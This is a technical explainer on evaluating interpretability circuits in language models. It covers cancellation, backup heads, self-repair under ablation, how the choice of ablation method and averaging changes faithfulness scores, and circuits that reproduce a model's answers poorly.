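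Niels and Iván suggest calculating the original minimality score for every group of components instead of for each component alone. That handles both toy cases. Removing the two z-components as a group doesn't matter for any choice of $K$, so they fail. Removing one half of the OR circuit matters a great deal when the other half is in $K$. But each component can be in the group, in $K$ or in neither, so 26 heads give $3^{26}$, or about 2.5 trillion, combinations to check.

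### What the search costs

Hadad and colleagues count how many times a search has to run the faithfulness test. In a model with $n$ components, a form of binary search finds a quasi-minimal circuit in about $\log n$ tests. Going through all the components repeatedly until no single one can be removed finds a locally minimal circuit in at most about $n^2$ tests. Neither procedure guarantees subset minimality.

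If adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful, one pass through the components is enough to find a subset-minimal circuit. Cancellation violates this condition, since {A} is faithful and {A, z} is not. A search that starts from the full toy model and removes one component at a time stops immediately and returns all three, because removing any one of them makes the circuit unfaithful.

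Hadad and colleagues prove that the condition holds for some demanding faithfulness tests, which cover whole continuous ranges of inputs and replacement values. The proof assumes that combining activations from different inputs always gives a state the model could reach. Our two z-components break that assumption because they never take unmatched values. Such tests are also slow. On small image classifiers, circuit searches with certified guarantees averaged between three minutes and an hour and a half, while ordinary searches took less than a second.

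Finding the smallest circuit is even harder. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied networks made only of MLP layers, with single neurons as components. They proved that deciding whether a faithful circuit of a given size exists is NP-complete even for one input, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. Requiring the circuit to be faithful on all possible inputs makes the problem harder still. The problem remains hard for shallow networks and under the standard kinds of approximation they considered. They left open how hard it is to find a subset-minimal circuit of any size, but a quasi-minimal circuit for a single input is easy to find.

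These are worst-case results, so the problem might be easier in trained models, though Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far suggests otherwise. They argue that common discovery methods, which remove one component at a time, are well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. That would help to explain why published circuits contain surplus parts, since only one component of a quasi-minimal circuit is guaranteed to matter.

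A researcher who already has a circuit can use less compute by ablating every pair of heads in it, since a 26-head circuit contains only 325 pairs. This would reveal any two heads that cancel as cleanly as the z-components do, but it would miss cancellation among three or more.

### Backup heads

Backup causes the opposite error. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name mover heads of the IOI circuit at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, even though these heads seemed to write the answer. Someone who started with this ablation could easily have concluded that the heads hardly mattered.

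Of the eight backup heads that took over, four behave like ordinary name movers, two attend equally to both names and copy both, and two mostly attend to the repeated name.

"Backup" may also be a poor name for what these heads generally do. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, report that on more general text the backup heads sometimes move names without any ablation. When they fed the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers normally read, those heads began moving names too. Possibly both kinds of head respond to the same signal, and the earlier heads remove it after moving the name. The later heads would then be inactive on IOI sentences only because they come later.

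Niels and Iván use a second toy model to show how backup components affect the criteria. The task needs component A and either $B_1$ or $B_2$. In the intact model, $B_1$ suppresses $B_2$, which becomes active only when $B_1$ is removed. The circuit {A, $B_2$} is faithful and minimal, even though $B_2$ does nothing in the intact model. It fails completeness, but so does {A, $B_1$}, the circuit the model actually uses. Only {A, $B_1$, $B_2$} meets all the criteria. Completeness therefore requires including every backup component, which Niels and Iván describe as a design decision with arguments on both sides. Backups belong in the circuit if the aim is to predict what the model does under ablation, but idle ones don't if the aim is to describe what the model does without intervention.

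### Measuring self-repair

Researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair. To measure it, Rushing and Nanda compare two quantities. A head's direct effect is the amount that its own output adds to the logit of the right token, without passing through any later component. The other quantity is the change in that logit when they ablate the head and let the rest of the model react. Then

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

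Suppose a head contributes 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2. The rest of the model has made up for the other 0.3. If it made up for the full 0.5, the logit would not change, and any method that selects components by ablating them one at a time would leave the head out.

Wang and colleagues guessed that backup came from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any of them. *The Hydra Effect*, a paper from Google DeepMind, counts against this as a general explanation because it found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter language model trained without dropout. The researchers gave the model factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of" and ablated whole attention layers. For most layers, ablation lowered the answer's score by less than the layer's direct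 effect, although one would expect a drop at least that large, since ablation can also disrupt later layers. In the paper's examples, a single later attention layer increased its contribution, while the other attention layers barely changed. Later MLPs, which had been lowering the answer's score, lowered it less.

Rushing and Nanda then looked at single heads on ordinary text in several model families, including Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, but the repair was usually incomplete and varied a lot from token to token. For some tokens it exceeded the head's direct effect, so the model did better without the head.

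Some of this repair comes from the model's final rescaling step rather than from backup components. Before a transformer turns its final sum into logits, it divides that vector by a number proportional to the vector's length. If a head's output points in the same direction as the rest of the sum, ablating the head makes the vector shorter. The model then divides by a smaller number, which makes every other contribution larger. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, although they warn against treating the number as precise. They advise either avoiding zero ablation, which changes the length most, or holding the rescaling fixed during the ablation.

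Rushing and Nanda also found self-repair that comes from cancellation, which they call anti-erasure. Suppose an early component adds $x$ to the right token's logit, and a later component reads that output and subtracts $0.7x$. Together they contribute $0.3x$. Ablating the early component leaves the later one with nothing to subtract, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$. By the formula this is $0.7x$ of self-repair, but no component has taken over any function. A few neurons often account for much of this repair. In Llama-7B, the neuron that repaired the most made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. The neurons responsible differ between prompts, so it would be hard to list them as fixed members of a circuit.

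Whether a cancelling component looks essential or idle thus depends on whether its partner takes its output as input. The two z-components were independent, so removing one left the other unopposed and made the removed one look essential. In anti-erasure, the opposing component responds to the output of its target, so removing the target also removes the opposition, and the target looks idle.

This kind of opposition seems to be common in newer models even without ablation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the vectors that successive layers add to the residual stream. In Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer's vector tended to point partly against the one before. The average cosine similarity was about −0.2, where 0 would mean unrelated directions and −1 exact opposites. Layers further apart did not show this pattern.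 Scaling one layer's output up or down changed the next layer's opposition roughly in proportion, which is good evidence that the next layer responds to that output. The next layer reverses nearly all of what the previous layer added along some directions and reinforces it along others.

When they removed a layer's output entirely, the next layer often added output in the removed direction instead of opposing it. This looks like self-repair, but they caution that such an extreme change puts the model in an unnatural state and that the compensation may have a separate cause.

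They found no systematic opposition between adjacent layers in GPT-2 or Microsoft's Phi models. Much of what researchers know about circuits comes from GPT-2 small, so researchers may underestimate how often partial cancellation affects ablation in newer models.

Rushing and Nanda are not very worried about repair when judging circuits in general, because a few components usually matter far more than the rest, and partial repair won't hide their large effects. But they warn that repair can be complete on a narrow task distribution, and it was nearly complete for the IOI name movers. Components near the cutoff may also end up on the wrong side of it if some are repaired more than others.

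### Whether negative heads belong in a circuit

Removing the IOI circuit's two negative heads, 10.7 and 11.10, raises its logit difference from 3.10 to 4.07, above the intact model's 3.56. The gap between circuit and model is 0.51 without these heads and 0.46 with them, so the two versions are almost equally faithful. The negative heads pass the minimality test only because its formula counts increases in performance as well as decreases.

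If the claim is only that the circuit can perform the task, there is no reason to include the cancelling components. A circuit can even score higher without them on a metric such as CPR, which rewards doing the task better than the full model does. But if the claim is about which components the intact model uses, they belong in the circuit, because they act on these sentences every time. The case for including them is stronger than the case for including the backup heads, most of which contribute little until someone ablates the name movers.

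Leaving out the negative heads also makes the model's reaction to ablation harder to explain. After Wang and colleagues ablated the name movers, the negative heads lowered the right name's logit by less, and head 10.7 even began to raise it. This is part of the reason the logit difference fell by only 5%, along with other heads taking over from the name movers. Someone working from a circuit without the negative heads would attribute the whole recovery to the backup heads. Rushing and Nanda connect the change in the negative heads to earlier work on "copy suppression", in which a head lowers the logit of a token that earlier components are about to copy. Once those components are gone, the head has less to suppress.

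### Gates found by removing and by restoring signals

Most circuit discovery methods search by removing signals. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) sorts connections into three kinds of gate to work out what such a search misses. If a component B receives signals from $A_1$ and $A_2$, then B needs both signals in an AND gate, either one is enough in an OR gate, and each contributes its own share in an ADDER gate.

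A researcher can remove one signal from a clean run or restore one signal in a corrupted run, with these results.

| Gate | Removing one signal | Restoring one signal |
|---|---|---|
| AND | Breaks B, so both edges show up | Does nothing |
| OR | Does nothing | Activates B, so both edges show up |
| ADDER | Weakens B, so both edges show up | Strengthens B, so both edges show up |

Removal-based searches can miss one or both edges of an OR gate. A greedy search deletes one of the two edges and, because this has no effect, leaves it deleted. The other edge is now essential, so the search keeps it. Which edge survives depends on the order in which the search tests them. Methods that train a mask over the edges also tend to keep only one, depending on how the mask is initialized. Methods that use gradients to estimate each edge's effect, with all the other edges in place, may find neither.

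Chen and colleagues derive two different "smallest" circuits from this. The smallest faithful circuit contains every AND and ADDER edge but only one edge from each OR gate. They use the weaker test of completeness, which removes the whole circuit at once, and the smallest circuit that passes it contains every OR and ADDER edge but only one edge from each AND gate. Removing this second circuit disables the task, but the circuit may be unable to perform the task alone.

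They fix this by searching in both ways and combining the results, which recovers all three kinds of gate. They also sort the edges by which search finds them. Edges that only removal finds count as AND, those that only restoration finds as OR, and those that both find as ADDER. They tested this sorting on the IOI task in GPT-2 small by deleting one or two edges into the same component. Deleting two edges did about as much damage as deleting one for AND gates, and much more for ADDER gates. For OR gates, deleting one did little. The two searches must return about the same number of edges, or some ADDER edges end up in the wrong group.

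The gates also fit the roles that Wang and colleagues assigned to the heads. AND gates mostly joined heads from different classes, such as duplicate token heads and previous token heads that both feed an induction head. OR gates mostly joined heads from the same class, such as several induction heads feeding one S-inhibition head.

On IOI and two other tasks, removing the combined circuits did more damage than removing same-sized circuits found by a removal-only search. The combined circuits also varied less between runs. With 5,000 edges on IOI and a mask-training method, combined circuits from different random seeds differed in about 510 fewer edges than removal-only circuits did. But the combined circuits weren't significantly more faithful, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it hard to show they are better.

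Combining the two searches doesn't completely solve either problem in this section. Removing or restoring either z-component changes the output, so the method would keep both and label them ADDER edges. Both searches would miss a backup component that is completely inactive in the clean run, because there is no signal to remove or restore. Chen and colleagues did recover connections into some of the backup name movers, but several of those heads are slightly active before any ablation. To find an inactive backup, a researcher has to ablate the main component first and see what takes over, as Wang and colleagues did.

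## How the ablation method and the averaging change the score

The 87% figure for the IOI circuit comes from one way of isolating it. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders isolated the same circuit in several other reasonable ways and got very different figures.

### Six choices in every faithfulness test

Miller and colleagues list six choices that a researcher has to make before a faithfulness test produces a number.

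| Choice | Options | What Wang and colleagues did for IOI |
|---|---|---|
| Granularity | Layers, heads and MLPs, neurons, learned features | Heads |
| Component type | Nodes, edges or whole paths | Nodes |
| Replacement value | Zero, noise, mean or resampled | Mean |
| Token positions | Every position, or specified ones | Specified ones |
| Direction | Remove the signal from a clean run, or restore it in a corrupted run | Remove |
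| Set | The circuit, or its complement (everything outside it) | Complement |

The component type determines how far an ablation spreads. Ablating a node changes what every later component receives from it, while ablating an edge changes what only one of those components receives. Ablating a path is more precise still, since it affects a single chain of components from input to output. But the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, so Miller and colleagues left paths out of their experiments.

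Token positions matter because a circuit can include a head at some positions in the sentence but not others. Wang and colleagues kept each circuit head only at its specified positions and ablated it everywhere else.

One can ablate or restore either the circuit or its complement, which gives four different tests. Ablating the circuit in a clean run and restoring its complement in a corrupted run both test whether the circuit is necessary. Ablating the complement in a clean run and restoring the circuit in a corrupted run both test whether the circuit is sufficient. These two sufficiency tests differ because a restored head sends its clean signal to every later component, including along edges that aren't in the circuit. If one ablates the edges of the complement instead, the clean signal can travel only through the circuit.

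Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies, including those that introduced the IOI, docstring and Greater-Than circuits, and found that no two made all six choices the same way. If one paper reports a score of 87% and another reports 80%, we may therefore learn very little about which circuit is better.

### Measuring the IOI circuit again

Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of edges, which specify which heads feed which, but they tested it by ablating whole heads. This leaves every connection between two circuit heads intact, whether or not the circuit includes it. Miller and colleagues instead ablated edges at the positions the circuit specifies, which most closely matches what Wang and colleagues had claimed. The median score was well over 100%, so on a typical prompt the isolated circuit prefers the right name more strongly than GPT-2 small does. Presumably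 the extra connections had, on balance, been reducing the logit difference.

Edge-level testing can also lower a score. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tested circuits for copying a repeated sequence in five Pythia models. Accuracy rose by up to 85 percentage points when the test kept every outgoing edge of each component that sends a signal in the circuit, instead of only the selected edges. So no fixed correction converts a node-level score into an edge-level one.

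The replacement value also affected the score. Resample ablation gave the IOI circuit lower scores than mean ablation, although the difference was statistically significant only when Miller and colleagues ablated nodes. They found a larger gap in a Pythia 2.8B circuit that recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. Mean-ablating the whole model left it with about 33% accuracy, the same as guessing. Resampling left it with 0%, because the replacement prompt always named an athlete from a different sport and its activations pushed the model towards that sport. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the same explanation for a result in Qwen2.5-32B, where swapping in neuron values from an alternative prompt reduced accuracy more than mean or zero ablation did. The explanation may not fully apply to IOI, because the replacement prompts there contain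 unrelated names and so don't directly favour the wrong name in the sentence.

Resampling isn't always the harder test, though. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that in early experiments, good scores were much easier to get with activation patching than with mean ablation, but the resulting circuits were unsatisfying. One likely reason is that paired prompts share most of their content, and patching leaves that content in place without the circuit having to supply it.

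Three further details moved the IOI score:

- Ablating at every token position, and not only at those the circuit specifies, consistently lowered it.
- The circuit did better on sentences that begin "When John and Mary" than on those that begin "When Mary and John", where Mary is the right answer in both cases.
- The score rose steadily with the number of prompts used to calculate the mean activations. Wang and colleagues used around seven per template. An average over so few prompts probably still carries traces of the particular names in them.

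Miller and colleagues argue that Wang and colleagues might have found a different circuit, and therefore a different algorithm, if they had used another ablation method. This is plausible, but Miller and colleagues re-scored the published IOI circuit and did not repeat the manual search that produced it.

### Circuits that are faithful only on average

Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all prompts before comparing circuit and model. One could also calculate a percentage for each prompt and then average the percentages. If $m_i$ is the model's logit difference on prompt $i$ and $c_i$ is the circuit's, the two formulas are

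$$\text{ratio of averages} = \frac{\sum_i c_i}{\sum_i m_i} \qquad\qquad \text{average of ratios} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{c_i}{m_i}$$

The following numbers are an illustration, not measurements.

| Prompt | Model | Circuit | Ratio | Size of gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | −1 | −20% | 6 |
| 2 | 4 | 7 | 175% | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 300% | 2 |
| Average | 3.33 | 3.00 | 152% | 3.67 |

The ratio of averages is 3.00/3.33, or 90%, which suggests a good circuit, but the average of ratios is 152%. The score on every prompt is more than 70 points away from 100%, and on prompt 1 the circuit prefers the wrong name. The ratio of averages is close to 100% because the circuit overshoots on two prompts by nearly as much as it falls short on the other. The original faithfulness formula, $|F(M) - F(C)|$, takes the absolute value after averaging, so these errors cancel. It gives a gap of 0.33 here, while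 the average absolute gap on a single prompt is 3.67, more than the model's average logit difference.

Miller and colleagues found a similar effect in the real IOI circuit, where the average of ratios was substantially higher than the ratio of averages. Scores on individual prompts varied widely, with an interquartile range of up to 50 percentage points and a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent. They concluded that the circuit is faithful on average but not on many single prompts. They think a good circuit's scores should have low variance across prompts as well as a good average, because otherwise its components may have been chosen partly because their errors balance out.

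Procedures that search for circuits can also have this weakness. *The Validation Gap* (2025), a study of how language models do and check arithmetic, adds edges to a circuit until the average of ratios is between 99% and 101%. A circuit can meet that condition even if hardly any prompt scores near 100%.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, consider the spread "largely benign". They point out that a ratio becomes very large when its denominator is close to zero. If the model's logit difference on prompt 3 were 0.01 instead of 1, and the circuit's were 2.01, the gap would still be 2, but the ratio would jump from 300% to 20,100%. In GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, the prompts with extreme ratios were mostly ones on which the model itself showed little of the behaviour, and the absolute gap between circuit and model tended to be smaller on those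 prompts. The extreme ratios appeared even when they searched for a separate circuit for every prompt, so the ratios can't come mainly from forcing one circuit onto many prompts.

They therefore prefer the ratio of averages. A little algebra shows why it is more stable:

$$\frac{\sum_i c_i}{\sum_i m_i} = \sum_i w_i\,\frac{c_i}{m_i}, \qquad w_i = \frac{m_i}{\sum_j m_j}$$

It is a weighted average of the same per-prompt ratios, with each prompt weighted in proportion to the model's own logit difference on it. In the illustration, the weights are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, so the 300% ratio on prompt 3 adds only 30 percentage points to the average.

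This is a good reason to ignore a score of 20,000% and to use the ratio of averages as the main figure, but it answers only part of the objection. GPT-2 small scores the right name above the wrong one on nearly every IOI prompt, and by a wide margin on average, so near-zero denominators are probably too rare to explain an interquartile range of 50 points. Errors can also cancel without small denominators. Prompt 1 in the illustration has the largest denominator of the three and the worst error, yet that error doesn't show in the ratio of averages.

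### An edge that belongs to the circuit under only one ablation

When two methods disagree about a trained model, it is hard to tell whether one of them is wrong. Miller and colleagues therefore used X-Proportion, a small transformer compiled with Tracr from a known program. At each position, it outputs the proportion of tokens so far that are "x". For the input y, x, z, x, w, the correct outputs are 0, 1/2, 1/3, 2/4 and 2/5.

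*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes how the compiled model does this. An MLP marks each token with 1 if it is an "x" and 0 otherwise. An attention head in the next layer then averages those marks over the positions up to the current one. The model's other attention layer and other MLP do nothing.

The head receives signals along two edges. The edge from the MLP carries the marks. The edge from the input carries the tokens and their positions, but the head uses only the positions, which it needs to select the right tokens to average over. The dispute is over whether the edge from the input belongs to the circuit.

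Suppose we resample it, using the input z, w, w, y, x as the replacement. The tokens on the edge change, but the head ignores them. The positions are still 1 to 5, exactly as before, so the output doesn't change and the edge looks unnecessary. If we replace the edge's signal with zeros, the positions disappear, the head can no longer select the right tokens, and the output is wrong. Now the edge looks essential. (Mean ablation would agree with resampling if one averages separately at each position, since it leaves constants unchanged.)

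Searching with one ablation method and scoring against a correct answer based on another made a search algorithm called ACDC look worse than it was. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), which introduced ACDC, compared three algorithms by how well they recovered known circuits. The correct answer for X-Proportion included the positional edge, as zero ablation requires, but the algorithms searched with resampled values, and ACDC did poorly. The paper mentions that the search missed components that depend only on position unless the replacement inputs had randomized positions. With zeros, ACDC recovered the circuit perfectly. Miller and colleagues instead changed the correct answer to the edges that resampling requires and made all three algorithms work with edges. All three then recovered the circuit perfectly.

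### What the choice of ablation decides

Miller and colleagues conclude from this that a set of prompts doesn't by itself determine a correct circuit, because the ablation partly defines the task. Under zero ablation, the X-Proportion circuit has to provide the positions as well as calculate the proportion, whereas under resampling the positions are already provided and it only has to do the calculation. Similarly, the IOI circuit under zero ablation must include whatever makes the model output a name at all. When the ablation instead uses averages over sentences with the same structure but different names, that part is already provided, and the circuit only has to produce the right name.

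Faithfulness scores are still meaningful, but only when the method is specified. Once a researcher has fixed the method, the score is a definite quantity that others can reproduce. In X-Proportion, both answers about the positional edge are correct, and anyone who reads the program can predict which ablation gives which answer.

Some choices are still better than others under this argument. Miller and colleagues hold that a researcher who specifies a circuit by edges should test it by ablating edges, and that the same applies to token positions. By that standard, the 87% is a score for a larger circuit than the one Wang and colleagues described. Averaging over seven prompts instead of a hundred only gives a worse estimate of the same mean, so that difference doesn't reflect a different task.

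A bad score under zero ablation is harder to interpret in a trained model like GPT-2 small than in the compiled X-Proportion model. Senthil Kumar (2026) uses resampling in *Circuit Condensation* because zeros can put a model in a state it never normally reaches. A drop in performance may then mean either that the edge mattered or that the input was unfamiliar. The choice of ablation method can also change which of two circuits seems better. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* found that the worse of two equally large Greater-Than circuits scored better on faithfulness in 4.4% of pairs under resampling and in 53.4% under zero ablation.

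### What to look for in a report

Researchers who report a faithfulness score have to state all six choices. They also have to name the prompts that supplied the replacement values and, for mean ablation, say how many prompts they used and whether they averaged by position and template. They should give the metric and the order of averaging as a formula, since "logit difference recovered" can refer to either of the two calculations above.

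The first test to ask for is one that matches the claim, ablating edges if the circuit consists of edges and specific positions if it specifies positions. A second replacement value is usually easy to add. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) runs its main experiments with zero ablation and repeats them with mean ablation, and *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) measures the same sets of heads under removal and under patching in both directions. If the two scores disagree, the next step is to find out what information one replacement removed and the other left in place. Separate scores for each template and name order also help, because a pooled average could hide the fact that a circuit works on only some of them.

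Small differences between scores may be noise. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) repeatedly redrew its test sets of 200 prompts to measure how much two estimates for the same circuit could differ by chance. The 95th percentile of that difference was between 2.8 and 7.5 percentage points on sequence-completion tasks, and higher on some other tasks.

To detect cancellation, a reader needs the spread of scores across prompts and the average absolute gap in logits. Miller and colleagues also recommend reporting the worst case, which doesn't require a huge sample. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a formula showing that, with 95% confidence, the largest error among 59 independently drawn prompts is at least as large as the error on 95% of all prompts from the same distribution. A tighter bound takes more than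 a thousand prompts.

Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso looked for worst cases among a million pairs of clean and replacement prompts for each of three circuits. They measured KL divergence, which is 0 when the circuit and the model give identical output probabilities and grows as those probabilities diverge. For IOI, the average was 5.15 and the maximum was 14.64. For Greater-Than, the average was 2.09 and the maximum was 5.31, and even in the ten worst cases the circuit's top prediction matched the model's. These figures, too, depend on the method, because the replacement prompts for IOI could differ in object and place as well as in names. Many of the worst IOI prompts were about giving someone a kiss or a necklace, which led the researchers to suspect that components outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts.

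## High faithfulness scores for circuits that predict the model badly

Automated methods search for circuits that score high on faithfulness, or on an estimate of it. Researchers then often cite a faithfulness score as evidence that the circuit is right. But a search through thousands of combinations of components may find one that scores well for reasons unrelated to how the intact model works.

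### Circuits that a search assembles from spare parts

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, a team at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero, so each neuron had only a few connections. For each of 20 tasks, they learned a mask over the model's nodes (neurons and similarly small units) that minimized both the task error and the number of nodes kept. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary models of similar ability. Each circuit could perform its task alone, and removing it severely harmed the model's performance.

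In a February 2026 post, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, an Anthropic fellow repeated this on models trained on short stories. One task was to continue a clause about a named person with "he" or "she". The fellow then changed the right answers to nonsense, "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The search still found a circuit that gave these answers more than 95% of the time, though it needed about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for the real task.

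Comparing this circuit's output with the intact model's would show that the circuit is wrong, since the intact model presumably doesn't answer "is". But if the model does perform the task, a circuit built from parts the model doesn't use for it gives the same answers as the model, so the comparison can't detect the error.

The circuits for the real tasks had problems too. In the intact model, one attention head attends from the end of the sentence to the name. The pruned circuit kept this head but none of the nodes that determine where it attends, so the head attended equally to every position. The circuit still worked because its remaining nodes respond strongly to names and hardly at all to other words.

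New prompts can expose such differences. Another task used sentences like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", which the model should continue with the pronoun for the first name. The search prompts always paired a man's name with a woman's, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that doesn't fit the second name. That shortcut fails when both names have the same gender. The intact model was right about 81% of the time on same-gender prompts, so it can't have been relying on the shortcut. The fellow ran the search 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 runs found circuits that reached the target score. Many of these circuits gave the right pronoun almost no probability on same-gender prompts.

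The final rescaling step, which also accounts for some self-repair, may be part of the cause. When most of the nodes are removed, it magnifies the rest, so a few nodes that push weakly towards the right answer can look sufficient. When the fellow held the rescaling at its original values, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same accuracy. However, they generalized better in one model and worse in a smaller one, so the rescaling can't be the whole explanation. A commenter on the post suggested that a search with very many nodes to ablate can choose a set whose effects cancel out in just the right way when removed. The commenter proposed ablating random or adversarially chosen subsets of the nodes outside the circuit, so that a circuit can't depend on one convenient combination.

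*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports a related problem with cross-layer transcoders, networks trained to imitate a model's computation in more readable units. In a toy model with a known circuit, a transcoder could replace a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step computations that gave the same outputs.

### Equal-sized circuits ranked in the wrong order

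In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (October 2026), Geng, Zhang and colleagues asked more generally whether, of two circuits of the same size, the one with the higher faithfulness score also reproduces the model's answers better.

One reason to doubt a high faithfulness score is called context distortion. When a researcher ablates everything outside a circuit, the circuit's components still run, but on inputs unlike those in the intact model. A circuit can therefore score well because its components happen to suit these altered inputs, even if it lacks parts that the intact model relies on.

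Geng and colleagues gave each circuit two scores. Validation faithfulness, $F$, is the negative KL divergence between the model's output and the isolated circuit's, averaged over 100 prompts. Held-out agreement, $Q$, is how often the isolated circuit gives the same answer as the model on another 100 prompts, including when the model is wrong. (For Greater-Than, they instead counted any valid year as a success.) $Q$ always used resample ablation, with activations from three other prompts, while $F$ used resample, mean or zero ablation. If circuit $B$ has the higher $Q$ and circuit $W$ the lower, faithfulness misranks the pair when

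$$Q(B) > Q(W) \quad\text{but}\quad F(W) > F(B)$$

To test whether the score alone could cause this, they first compared circuits without running any search. They started with published circuits for IOI, Greater-Than, docstring and acronym completion, and ten circuits from InterpBench, a collection of small models built to contain known circuits. They replaced between one component and 75% of the components in each circuit with the same number from outside it.

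Even when both scores used resampling, misranking occurred in all 14 tasks and affected between 4.4% and 7.8% of pairs in the four language-model tasks. For Greater-Than, the rate was 4.4% under resampling but 53.4% under zero ablation, so choosing the circuit that zero ablation scored as more faithful was slightly worse than choosing at random. The circuits that zero ablation wrongly favoured scored an average of 25.5 percentage points lower on $Q$. For IOI, however, the misranking rate was higher with mean ablation (24.7%) than with zero ablation (19.5%).

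In one InterpBench task, zero ablation ranked the known circuit below an edited version in 71.7% of comparisons, although those edited versions had a $Q$ 61 points lower on average.

Next, they compared circuits from real searches. They ran four discovery methods 30 times per task and took a circuit of the same size from each run. EAP and EAP-IG estimate each edge's effect from gradients, ACDC removes edges one by one, and Edge-SP learns a mask. The table gives the share of misranked pairs in the four language-model tasks. Both circuits in a pair come from the same method and the same task.

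| Method | Resample | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% |

Changing the metric didn't help much. Under resampling, with all four methods pooled, the rate was 18.0% for KL divergence, 16.4% for logit difference and 17.6% for probability difference.

The losses under resampling were mostly small. Among the 959 misranked pairs behind the first column, the median difference in $Q$ was 0.67 percentage points, and only 36 differed by 5 points or more. On tasks with a single answer per prompt, 0.67 points is two answers out of 300, and another set of prompts might easily reverse the order. So the rates of 13.2% to 24.4% probably include many pairs in which neither circuit is really better. The zero-ablation results are harder to dismiss as noise, since 506 of the 2,192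 misranked pairs there differed by at least 5 points.

### Restoring some of the intact signals

To test whether context distortion causes misranking, Geng and colleagues chose 100 misranked pairs of circuits from the discovery experiment. In each pair, the circuits differed by at least 0.5 points on $Q$, and faithfulness ranked them in the wrong order on both sets of prompts. Half of the pairs came from resampling. The researchers left both circuits unchanged but replaced some of the ablated signals with those the intact model produces on the same prompt. They tried up to 50 random selections of signals per pair, from about 80% of the receiving components down to 5%. A selection counted as a repair if it put the pair in the right order on both sets of prompts.

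This worked for 96 of the 100 pairs, including 49 of the 50 from resampling. In 60 cases, selecting at the 5% level was enough, which typically meant restoring the inputs to a single component.

The result supports their explanation, but less strongly than the 96% figure suggests. With up to 50 attempts, some selections might succeed by luck, particularly when two circuits are nearly tied. Checking each repair on separate prompts partly guards against this. They ran no matched random controls, so it is unclear how often the same procedure turns a correct ranking into a wrong one.

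A more basic limit is that $Q$ is itself a resampling test of behaviour, so it also puts circuits in a distorted context and does not measure the mechanism. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit can match the model's answers without containing the actual mechanism. A "worse" circuit here is one that gives the model's answers less often when isolated by resampling. The Greater-Than result therefore shows that zero ablation and resampling give sharply conflicting results for those circuits, and the study uses resampling as the standard.

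Some evidence supports using resampling in that role. The ten known InterpBench circuits had a $Q$ of 97% or more, and $Q$ generally fell as the edits grew. The published IOI circuit had a $Q$ of 99%, which fell to 95% with a twentieth of the edges swapped and 66% with a fifth swapped. But for docstring, even the published circuit gave the model's answer only 34% of the time, and several discovery methods found circuits that did slightly better.

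### Whether a circuit makes the model's mistakes

On IOI, GPT-2 small picks the wrong name in fewer than 1% of prompts. A circuit that always picked the right name would agree with the model about 99% of the time, and a test on 100 prompts could hardly distinguish it from a perfect copy.

A month before the misranking study, the same research group published *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, which counts the model's mistakes separately. Zhang, Geng and colleagues generated 100,000 IOI prompts and kept the 884 that the model got wrong and 10,000 that it got right. They checked how often several circuits chose the same name as the model. These are the results under mean ablation.

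| Circuit | Size | Faithfulness | Agreement when the model is right | Agreement when it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues' circuit | 26 heads | 0.96 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 402 edges | 1.17 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 edges | 0.99 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning | about 260 edges | 1.49 | 98.3% | 11.4% |

There are only two names to choose from, so a circuit that disagrees with GPT-2 small's wrong answer gives the right one. The manual circuit does this on about 85% of the prompts that GPT-2 small gets wrong. All three automated search methods aimed to match the model's whole output distribution, including its mistakes, rather than to find right answers.

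The rarity of mistakes in the search prompts doesn't seem to fully explain why circuits reproduce them badly. In one experiment with Gemma-2 on hard science questions, the model got 38% of the search prompts wrong, yet a circuit with 1% of the edges reproduced 80.3% of the model's right answers and only 54.4% of its wrong ones. In an ACDC search on IOI, giving the errors half of the total weight raised agreement on them from 9.3% to 37.0% but lowered agreement on the other prompts from 98.7% to 91.0%.

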